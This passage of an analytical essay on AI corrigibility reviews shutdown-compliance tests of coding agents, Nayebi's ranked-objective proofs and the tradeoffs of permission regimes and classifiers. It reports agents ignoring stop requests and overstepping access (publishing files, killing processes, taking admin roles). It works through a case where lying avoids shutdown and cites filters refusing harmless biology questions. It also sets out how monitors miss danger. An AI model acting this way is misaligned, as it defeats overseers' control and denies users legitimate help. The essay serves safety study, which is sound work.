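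In most failures on the two programming collections, the model kept issuing commands without any refusal. A monitor that looked only for refusals would miss these cases.

The wording and timing of the request also mattered. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's non-compliance rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a task to 6.1 per cent near the end, when models' responses more often cited being nearly finished as a reason not to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent, mainly because its responses showed less suspicion of the request. A company that tests one model with one request on one kind of work may therefore get a misleading result.

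These rates are much lower than the 88 to 95 per cent in the earlier experiment, but they don't establish that newer models are safer. Schlatter and colleagues announced a coming shutdown without at first telling the model to allow it, whereas Biyani and colleagues told the model directly to stop. The percentages measure how often a model declines a request, not how often a whole set of controls fails, and an operator who ends the session from outside does not need the model to agree. The test also could not show whether other processes would keep running after a model agreed to stop, because the experimenters blocked the commands the models proposed.

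The lowest rates also look more precise than they are. Four models had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1 per cent. But the tests came from 50 recorded sessions, and counting each session as one observation raises the bound to about 6 per cent.

Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, to judge how recognisable their tests were. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81. By this measure, the SWE-chat tests, which were built from real sessions, were quite realistic, though the two models may not detect the same clues as the models under test.

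All of these tests begin after a request to stop, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. The models were also pursuing goals the experimenters had given them, so the results do not show how a model would respond if training had left it with a harmful goal of its own. Biyani and colleagues suggest investigating this with models that researchers have deliberately trained to have such goals.

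## A fixed set of ranked safety objectives

Some models in these tests carried on because they put the task ahead of the order to stop. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants to rule this out by design. His agent has five ranked objectives. Its task ranks last, and no success at the task can make up for breaching any of the four safety objectives above it. He calls the design the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. His theorem for a single decision proves most of what he claims, under strict assumptions, but his theorem for a series of decisions guarantees much less than it appears to.

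### Why a short list

The argument for having few objectives comes from a companion paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In it, Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation in which *N* participants, human or machine, exchange messages about *M* objectives until their estimates agree to within a tolerance ε. He proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

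*MN*² log(1/ε),

even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Going from five objectives to 500 multiplies this minimum by 100, which is demanding but not impossible. Nayebi's stronger conclusion, that aligning a system to "all human values" will not work, depends on cases where the number of objectives grows with the number of possible situations, as it would if people wanted something different in every state of the world. Human values probably have more structure than that, though nobody knows how much.

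Even with only five objectives, an agent has to recognise a lie or an irreversible step in situations it has never met. Nayebi accepts that training cannot cover every situation in a large environment, and recommends concentrating on those that matter most for safety. He chooses corrigibility because it is fairly neutral. People who disagree about ethics may still all want to be able to correct a machine.

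### The five objectives

In Nayebi's version of the off-switch game, the agent can also send the person a message. Each objective gives the result a score.

| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
| 2 | Keeping the switch reachable | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, otherwise negative, down to −1 |
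| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the agent causes no side effects, otherwise negative, down to −1 |
| 5 | Task reward | The value of the result, between −*B* and *B* |

The low-impact score adapts an existing method called attainable utility preservation. Designers choose *k* quantities between 0 and 1, such as whether the power supply stays on, and compare what the agent expects after its move with what it would expect if it did nothing:

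*U*<sub>4</sub> = −(1/*k*) Σ |E[*u*<sub>*i*</sub> after doing nothing] − E[*u*<sub>*i*</sub> after the move]|.

If there are two quantities, and a move lowers the chance that the power stays on from 100 to 60 per cent without affecting the other quantity, the score is −0.4/2 = −0.2.

One of the quantities Nayebi suggests is whether the agent's own objectives stay unchanged. The score compares the result with doing nothing, so the agent loses points both for causing a change and for blocking one that people were going to make anyway. The penalty for blocking discourages the agent from entrenching its objectives. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on corrigibility, stresses that AIs must not fight people's attempts to change their values. The drawback is that the agent also loses points if it reports a flaw in its objectives and people then correct it, whereas Soares and colleagues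 would prefer an agent that helps with such corrections.

A strict ranking would work like alphabetical order, with each objective mattering only when all the higher ones are tied. Nayebi approximates this with a weighted sum,

*U* = α<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub>*U*<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub>*U*<sub>4</sub> + α<sub>5</sub>*U*<sub>5</sub>,

in which each weight is larger than the next.

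He also proves that no single stream of reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where shutdown earns nothing, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to always receive more than twice the highest genuine amount. A reward-maximising agent will tamper whenever it can, and will avoid shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than nothing.

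Splitting the reward into five parts cannot alone avoid this result, because the weighted sum is still a single number. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights stop the task from ever outweighing safety. The protection therefore depends on a reliable limit *B* on what the task can be worth.

### The theorem for one decision

The gaps have to satisfy three conditions, which Nayebi expresses as safety margins that must all be positive:

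Δ<sub>1</sub> = 2α<sub>1</sub> − 2α<sub>3</sub> − α<sub>4</sub> − 2*B*α<sub>5</sub>

Δ<sub>2</sub> = 2α<sub>3</sub> − α<sub>4</sub> − 2*B*α<sub>5</sub>

Δ<sub>3</sub> = −*c*α<sub>4</sub> − 2*B*α<sub>5</sub>

Here *c* is the low-impact score of a move with side effects. Suppose the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the task is worth at most 1, and side effects are all or nothing, so *c* = −1. Each margin then compares the worst result of a safe choice with the best result of an unsafe one.

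| Choice | Safe choice at its worst | Unsafe choice at its best | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask or act without approval | 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | −8 + 4 + 1 = −3 | 3 |
| Tell the truth or lie | 8 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 8 | 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 |
| Avoid side effects or cause them | 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 | 8 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 10 | 1 |

In the first row, an agent that asks for approval but lies, causes side effects and fails at its task scores higher than one that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly. The best policy is therefore to always ask for approval, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and to pursue the task only within those limits.

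The weight of 5 on keeping the switch reachable does not appear in any margin. Nayebi reasons that waiting never disables the switch, so an agent that always waits automatically satisfies this objective. Waiting itself does not disable the switch, but a person could still approve an action that does.

Under Nayebi's theorem, the agent asks the person no matter how sure it is or how poor the person's judgement is. This is an advantage over the result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose robot stops deferring once it trusts its own judgement more than the person's. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's framework as an alternative that meets the criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

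Messages also help when the agent and the person know different things. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, Nayebi's agent could tell the person which code it had and let her decide, so it would gain nothing by bypassing her.

The agent may still choose its true statements selectively. In Nayebi's proof, once the agent has satisfied the safety objectives, it sends whichever truthful message leads to the highest expected task reward, given how the person is likely to respond. If the task reward is slightly wrong, the agent may mention an action's benefits and leave out a drawback that would make the person refuse. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible results, but that objective might not block an omission whose effects people can reverse.

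The margins depend on how much the task can be worth. If the task in the example could be worth 2 instead of 1, the first two margins would shrink to 1 and the third would fall to −1, so the agent might cause side effects to get a better result. Designers can avoid this by capping the task reward, but the agent would then be indifferent between a good result at the cap and a much better one.

Mild side effects cause a similar problem. The move that endangered the power supply scored −0.2, which lowers the total by only 0.6 points at a weight of 3. A good result at the task can score up to 2 points more than a bad one, so the agent might accept a 40 per cent risk of a power cut. The proof therefore works only if *c* stands for the mildest side effect that designers want to rule out, not the worst. To rule out the danger to the power supply, they would need a low-impact weight above 10 and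 would have to raise the three higher weights too.

Nayebi suggests either rounding small impacts up to a fixed minimum or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up is safer, because with a threshold an agent could stay just below it at every step while the harm accumulated. The score would not include the accumulated harm, because it compares each step with doing nothing at that step.

### Errors in learning and planning

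Real agents learn their objectives imperfectly and do not always find the best plan. Nayebi calls the first problem model error and the second control error, and shows that the chance of a failure is at most

(1/Δ<sub>1</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>3</sub>)(ε<sub>control</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>).

With the example margins of 3, 3 and 1, and errors of 0.01 each, the upper bound on the failure rate is (5/3) × 0.05, or about 8.3 per cent. The actual rate could be much lower.

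An error of 0.01 is much harder to achieve than it sounds, because the theorem uses the largest error in any possible situation. The paper's abstract instead describes learning each objective to a certain mean-squared error, which would allow a few large mistakes among many accurate scores. If a single false sentence gets the learned truthfulness score of a true one, the total is wrong by 8 points in that situation, and the bound rises far above 100 per cent. Somewhat weaker assumptions might be enough, since the proof uses only average errors under particular policies. Even so, an agent that maximises a learned score will tend to seek out situations where the score is too high.

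### The theorem for a series of decisions

An agent that works for days makes many decisions, and earlier ones affect its later rewards. Nayebi extends the game to *T* rounds with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a point in the next round worth γ points now. Any new agent that the agent creates inherits the same five objectives.

To prove that the agent still asks, he changes one unapproved act into a request and compares the results. The change gains at least the first margin in that round, but it may also make every later round worse. He therefore requires each margin to be larger than the most that the later rounds could lose:

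Δ<sub>*j*</sub> > 2(α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>) γ/(1 − γ).

This condition appears to be very restrictive. The top three weights are all larger than α<sub>4</sub>, so the sum in brackets is more than 4α<sub>4</sub>. The third margin can never exceed α<sub>4</sub>, because −*c* is at most 1. The condition therefore requires

α<sub>4</sub> > 8α<sub>4</sub> γ/(1 − γ),

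which means that γ must be below 1/9. Meeting the conditions on the other two margins as well lowers the limit to 1/11, and for the example weights it is 1/43. An agent with a discount factor of 1/9 values a point ten rounds from now at less than a billionth of a point today, so it could hardly plan a task that takes days. Reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors close to 1, such as 0.99.

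The appendix to the July 2025 version gives a discount factor limit of 1/3 for *c* = −1. Nayebi obtains it by checking when increasing α<sub>4</sub> raises the third margin faster than it raises the possible loss. But designers who keep increasing α<sub>4</sub> must eventually increase the three higher weights too, which adds to the possible loss. For larger discount factors, he proposes capping rewards. Capping the task reward alone would not help, because the limit of 1/9 applies even if the task is worth nothing. The version published in February 2026 keeps the same condition.

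In the case this proof does not cover, a patient agent could have a real reason to misbehave. Suppose a person is about to shut the agent down for good, and one lie would dissuade her. With the example weights, the lie loses the agent 8 points, because its truthfulness score falls from +1 to −1. Staying on lets it earn 8 points for deference in each later round. Over a long run, those points are worth 8γ/(1 − γ) now, where γ is the discount factor, so lying gives the agent a higher total if γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, the later points are worth 72. Changing the weights cannot raise the threshold for γ above two thirds, because deference must weigh more than truthfulness.

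The points for asking thus give the agent a reason to keep running. Designers could probably remove this incentive by scoring safe behaviour 0 and breaches negatively. Only the task would then give the agent a reason to continue, and a large enough penalty for lying could outweigh it. At γ = 0.99, with a task worth between −1 and 1 per round, the penalty would have to be about 200 points. A theorem that used such scores might well cover patient agents.

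Learning and planning errors weaken the existing theorem further. The bound on failure over *T* rounds contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>.

The bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. With the example weights, γ has to be below 1/43, so the factor is already above 44 for two rounds. Errors of 0.01 then give a bound of more than 3.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound grows this quickly because an agent that discounts the future heavily loses very little, as measured today, by planning to misbehave later, so a small planning error leaves room for almost certain failure in a later round. If both errors are exactly zero, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

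Nayebi also proposes a control meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (complete loss of control). Designers assign each action a risk that raises the meter. If the agent commits none of the failures he lists, he bounds the chance that the meter exceeds a level λ within *T* rounds by exp(−λ²/2*T*). For a nearly complete loss of control within 100 rounds, this bound is about 99.5 per cent. That is below certainty, as he claims, but offers almost no reassurance. The proof also requires that no action increase the expected loss of control more than doing nothing would, which effectively excludes any action with an assigned risk.

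The last part of the theorem concerns whether people are better off than if they had shut the agent down immediately. Let *g* be the lowest expected value of the task in any history without a failure. With no errors, the guaranteed benefit is at least

(*g* − *B*)(1 + γ + … + γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>).

But *B* is the task's maximum value, so *g* cannot exceed *B* and the guarantee cannot be above zero. Nayebi writes that his condition is meaningful when *g* is at least *B*. This requires *g* to equal *B*, which means the task always has its maximum value. Any error then makes the guarantee negative.

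The result for one decision is better because it measures benefit against zero. With *g* = 0.5 and the errors from the example, the expected benefit is at least 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.083, or about 0.375. The bound for many rounds becomes useless because it allows immediate shutdown to be worth *B* in every round. Fixing the value of shutdown at zero would probably give a more useful bound.

### An agent that always asks

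Nayebi counts three things as failures: acting or shutting down without approval, lying, and causing side effects. The agent that his theorems describe is therefore motivated to ask permission before every action, however trivial, which causes delays.

This makes the guarantee less relevant to a control set, which leaves an agent free to act until somebody stops it. A coding agent that edited files without asking but halted instantly on request would satisfy many operators, but it would fail in Nayebi's sense at its first edit. The agent Conitzer proposes, which shuts itself off when it escapes from a sandbox, would also fail. Nayebi penalises shutting down unasked because Soares and colleagues did not want an agent to cause its own shutdown, but in an emergency an operator might be glad if it did.

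Designers could in principle use the same ranking for an agent that acts without approval unless ordered to stop, by applying the deference penalty only when it ignores such an order. The proof for one decision would not carry over unchanged, because it relies on the agent waiting for approval to establish that the switch stays reachable. Without that wait, the second objective alone would have to prevent sabotage.

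### What the overseer has to supply

An agent that always asks for approval can still do harm if its overseer approves harmful actions. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other. In one example, each action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent asks every time, tells the truth and would stop if told to, but the result is still −2. An agent that disables its off switch and then does something slightly useful, on the other hand, benefits people without being corrigible.

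To connect the two, Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's standard of shutdown instructability. He restates it as three conditions, one of which applies to the person:

- **Obedience:** if the person orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the person orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down.
- **Caution:** shutting down at the start has an expected value of at least zero.

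Carey and Everitt proved that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that the expected benefit to people is not negative. In the one-decision theorem, Nayebi's agent provides obedience, but the person has to provide vigilance, and caution depends on the situation in which people use the agent. In his example, a vigilant overseer would have reduced the loss from 2 to 1 by refusing, but people would still have been worse off because there was no harmless way to stop.

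The person can approve a harmful action and still be vigilant, if the evidence she had made it look worthwhile. But she has to judge that evidence correctly every time, and the agent chooses part of it. OpenAI's staff did not meet this standard when they gave their mistaken all-clear on 27 June.

People can benefit from an agent even when oversight does not meet the condition. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are worth +1 each and 10 are worth −200 each, while a refused action is worth nothing. If the overseer approves all the good actions, people benefit overall as long as she rejects just over half of the bad ones. If each bad action is worth −10,000, she has to reject about 99 per cent of them. The agent is equally obedient in both cases, so how vigilant the overseer must be depends on how much harm a single mistaken approval could do.

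### From theorems to trained models

Nayebi's claims about practical use became more modest as he revised the paper. In July 2025 he called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested how to measure each objective in a language model. Developers could measure deference by the probability that the model produces a signal to stop, truthfulness by tests such as TruthfulQA (which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and impact by comparing the model's internal states. In the version published in February 2026, he drops these suggestions and says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

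The revision seems right. A model could answer every TruthfulQA question correctly and still lie about which files it had deleted, and honesty about its own actions matters more to an overseer. A difference between internal states is also not obviously related to damage in the outside world. Until developers can measure the objectives well, they cannot tell how large the model error is, so they cannot calculate the bound on failure.

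Anthropic takes a less formal approach with Claude. Claude's constitution, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from the model, ranks support for human oversight high but gives no proof that a trained model will act accordingly. A ranking in ordinary language can apply to situations that no formal score covers, but the model has to interpret it, and nobody can calculate a safety margin from it.

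Evidence for this approach has to come from how trained models behave. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 obeyed genuine stop requests much more reliably when it could check their signatures. These tests do not show how much the constitution contributed to this behaviour, because Anthropic also trains its models in other ways.

Nayebi suggests keeping the reward that companies already use to train models on human feedback as the task reward, and ranking his safety objectives above it. Researchers could then compare a model trained this way with an ordinarily trained one on the same stop requests. They could also include cases where a lie would keep the model running, because the theorem for many rounds does not rule out lying by a patient agent.

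## What permission regimes prevent and what they cost

Nayebi's agent asks before every action because its objectives reward asking. A permission regime imposes a similar rule from outside, so it does not depend on the agent's objectives, and it can cover only some actions. The strictest regimes forbid people to build certain systems, while the loosest allow any action that a filter does not recognise as dangerous.

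### From bans to filters

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. They unveiled their bill on 23 September, and it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, so the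 permission regime would partly serve to keep shutdown controls working.

The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This arguably describes models already on sale. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is much narrower, but a developer may not know whether a system meets it until the system exists.

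A regulator who wants to act earlier needs something measurable in advance, such as computing power. Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), applies to systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. He wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and he expects "Tool AI" without that combination to deliver most of what people want, including better medicine and faster science. If he is right, people would lose fairly little from a ban. But an agent that can work on a software project for days is useful largely because it is both autonomous and general, and developers will want to make it more intelligent too.

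In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz would limit a system's capabilities more selectively, keeping it strong in the abilities its task requires and weak in those that would make it uncontrollable. An assistant for drug research, for example, would understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it would be bad at persuading people and unable to copy itself to other computers. A trustworthy person or a non-AI program would assess every experiment before the assistant ran it. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an existing system that is both very useful and bounded. He concedes that in many fields, including medical research, the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that can do great damage.

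A list of allowed actions limits what a system may do, whatever it is capable of. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a list for the company's coding agent. The agent may read and search files without approval, and it may edit files inside the project folder because users can review and undo those changes. Users can also add their own rules. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had added rules for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything, so auto mode sets such broad rules aside.

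Claude Code used to ask the user about each action that no list covered. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have used auto mode by default, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks each action.

Filters on whole subjects, such as Claude Fable 5's classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, are looser because they let through everything they do not recognise. When the classifiers hand a biology request to a weaker model (Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*), the user usually still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

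### Harms that a stop cannot reach

The main argument for requiring permission is that some harms, like the published file in the earlier example, become irreversible before a stop can take effect. A reviewer could have spent a whole day on the request to publish that file, because it would have stayed unpublished until the reviewer approved it.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, when asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The publication and the deletions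 could have done lasting damage within minutes. The administrative role would have harmed nobody by itself, but an agent with that role can do much more damage before someone stops it, and may be able to interfere with the attempt to stop it.

Dangerous knowledge is an even clearer case. If a model tells someone how to make a pathogen more contagious, shutting the model down a second later does not make them forget. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for its biology filters. It accepted more false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic.

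A check made before an agent acts also has less evidence to go on than one made during or after. A monitor can detect an unauthorised connection or disappearing files, while a reviewer has only the proposed command and what led up to it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The command looks the same whichever the user meant, so the reviewer has to guess.

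### The safety tax

Thorstad objects to safety measures whose drawbacks are out of proportion to the danger. His main example is an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs. He compares it to a person who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he ends up in jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does the best it can in a run of any given length but ignores that it could choose a longer run.

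Suppose the best possible result is 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 9. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 5 on average. Yet the neutral agent gets a perfect score on the measure of usefulness that Cullen and colleagues used, because that measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length:

0.5 × (1/1) + 0.5 × (9/9) = 1.

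If the long run offers 99 coins, the neutral agent collects 50 and loses 49. Thorstad concludes that the loss can be arbitrarily large, which is true of the number of coins. But the agent never loses more than half of what it could have had when there are two possible lengths, and could lose nearly 90 per cent when there are ten.

Thorstad is criticizing this way of training agents, and his example says nothing directly about permission regimes. But permission regimes also impose a safety tax, even on harmless work, since every action that needs a decision has to wait for one. Apart from monitoring and false alarms, a stop imposes little burden until somebody uses it. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures, such as those that protect privacy, are worth the burden. He worries that people who are too pessimistic about the causes of unsafe behaviour will accept a safety tax for protection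 they do not need. Whether that has happened with permission regimes depends on how much of a burden they impose and how much harm they prevent.

### The cost of approving each action

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Approving an hour of the agent's work then takes

200 × 30 = 6,000 seconds,

or 100 minutes. One person cannot keep up with one agent, and a company with a hundred agents would need about 167 people who did nothing else. If the agent waits for every answer, an hour of work takes two hours and forty minutes. A list that exempts nine actions in ten reduces the approval time to ten minutes, provided that the exempted actions really are safe.

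Most people do not spend 30 seconds on each request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of them, up from 93 per cent in its earlier account. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent on coding tasks. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

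Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At 200 actions an hour, an agent that asked permission for every action would reach its fiftieth request in 15 minutes.

The testers worked in a study environment with no project of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with a real database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human check would have raised the share caught from 89 to just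 under 90 per cent.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger than a single command. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may often do so because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently read the plans. Approving a plan would also take much less time than approving each command, but it would leave the individual steps unchecked, and an agent can depart from its plan.

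### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode replaces the person with two checks by the same model. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons at more length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is instructed to judge what the program does. This partly addresses the weakness of OpenAI's scanner, which checked actions one at a time.

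When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two checks together blocked 0.4 per cent. For an agent that takes 200 actions an hour, that cuts mistaken blocks from 17 an hour to fewer than one. But of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the two checks together missed 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the first check alone. With so few cases, the true rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded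 that the user had consented to it.

An outside test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built from four common tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, with instructions that were more or less specific. The testers counted 142 of the agent's 253 actions as dangerous and 111 as harmless. Auto mode let through 115 of the dangerous actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the harmless ones (19.8 per cent).

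Part of the problem was the list of allowed actions. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones it checked. These figures imply that it missed about 64 and that the other 51 dangerous actions that got through never reached it. Claude Code had already allowed those 51 as routine, but an agent can do damage through file edits that each look ordinary.

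The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem, because the outside test concentrated on ambiguous requests. Another Claude model labelled which actions were dangerous and people checked the labels, but whether an agent has exceeded a vague instruction is often debatable. The test also used Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Still, people give agents vague instructions, so Anthropic's 89 per cent figure for clearly dangerous commands probably overstates how well auto mode works in general.

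Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

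### Harmless questions turned away

Filters on whole subjects require no work from users, but they block people who have done nothing suspicious. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected examples that users posted when Fable 5 returned in July after its withdrawal. The filters had flagged a question about caterpillar metamorphosis, a question about mitochondria, and a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The model's notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". These examples do not show how often this happened, since people rarely post questions that a model answers normally. But Anthropic had acknowledged at the June launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

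*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent while continuing to bar work in virology and toxicology. If the company did not accept more risk, at least 85 of every 100 earlier blocks had stopped requests that it now considers acceptable. The reduction does not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistaken, or what share of all biology questions the filters used to block. Outside researchers could measure both by sending the model a large set of ordinary questions.

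The cybersecurity filters became stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the new classifier, which blocks the jailbreak from June, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocking one narrow jailbreak therefore inconveniences many programmers. Anthropic still intends Fable 5 to help with routine security tasks and to hand off only offensive ones, such as building malware. But attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a filter often cannot distinguish their requests.

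Agents may trigger such filters more often than people do, because an agent can read hundreds of pages in a session and any of them could contain a passage that gets flagged. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback to a weaker model.

Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that the greater harm lies in the future. The biologist fears that Anthropic's warnings will lead to heavy regulation, which could halt the development of models for laboratory science. Those models might greatly speed up the discovery of new treatments over the coming decades. The biologist asks readers to imagine every new model with the filters that Fable 5 had at release, which would block questions about personal health and undergraduate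 coursework.

That prediction looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic voluntarily loosened the filters in August. Blocked users also fall back to another model, so they lose only the difference between the two. But the concern about treatments is reasonable, and it is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an undiscovered drug would have saved. A law would also be harder to loosen than a company's filter.

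### When permission is worth its cost

A simple formula can show when permission is better than relying on a stop. Let *b* be the benefit of a task, *p* the chance that the task leads to serious harm if there is no safeguard, and *h* the size of that harm. A permission regime averts a share *r* of the expected harm but loses a share *f* of the benefit. A stop averts a share *s* and, to keep things simple, costs nothing. The expected values are

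permission: (1 − *f*)*b* − *ph*(1 − *r*)

stop: *b* − *ph*(1 − *s*).

Permission is better if

*ph*(*r* − *s*) > *fb*.

The left side is the additional harm that permission averts, and the right side is the benefit it gives up. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *b* = 100, *p* = 0.001, *r* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3. Permission then gives up a benefit of 30. If the harm is 10,000, permission averts 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.4 = 4 more than the stop, so the stop is better. If the harm is 1,000,000, permission averts 400 more and is better. The two are equally good at a harm of 75,000.

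| Size of the harm | Value with a stop | Value with permission | Value of not using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 69 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −400 | −30 | 0 |

In the last row, permission is far better than the stop, but not using the system is better still. With these numbers, not using the system is better than using it with either safeguard alone whenever the harm exceeds 700,000, which is the argument for a ban. An operator could also use both safeguards. If the stop averts half of the harm that gets past the permission check, the value in the last row rises from −30 to 20, and the system is worth using again. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an agent that deceives the reviewer may well deceive the monitor too.

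The result depends heavily on how fast the harm happens. If the stop always comes too late, *s* is 0, and permission is better for any harm above about 33,000. If the harm is slow and the stop averts 85 per cent of it, permission is better only for harms above 600,000. If *s* is at least as large as *r*, permission is never better, however large the harm.

That last case could well apply to approval by hand. If reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as the testers did, they would prevent less harm than the stop in the example and still slow the work down. A classifier can do much better. If it catches 83 per cent and loses 0.4 per cent of the benefit, in line with Anthropic's measurements, permission is better for any harm above about 1,200. If it catches only 19 per cent, as in the outside test, the stop is better however large the harm. Whether to rely on such a classifier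 therefore depends much more on how well it recognises dangerous actions than on the inconvenience it causes.

For the largest harms, *p* is mostly guesswork. If the chance of harm is a tenth of what people believe, the harm must be ten times as large before requiring permission is better, or 750,000 in the original example. This is Thorstad's worry, since people who overestimate *p* will accept restrictions that do more harm than they prevent. An underestimate is just as possible, and the resulting harm may fall on people who never shared in the benefit.

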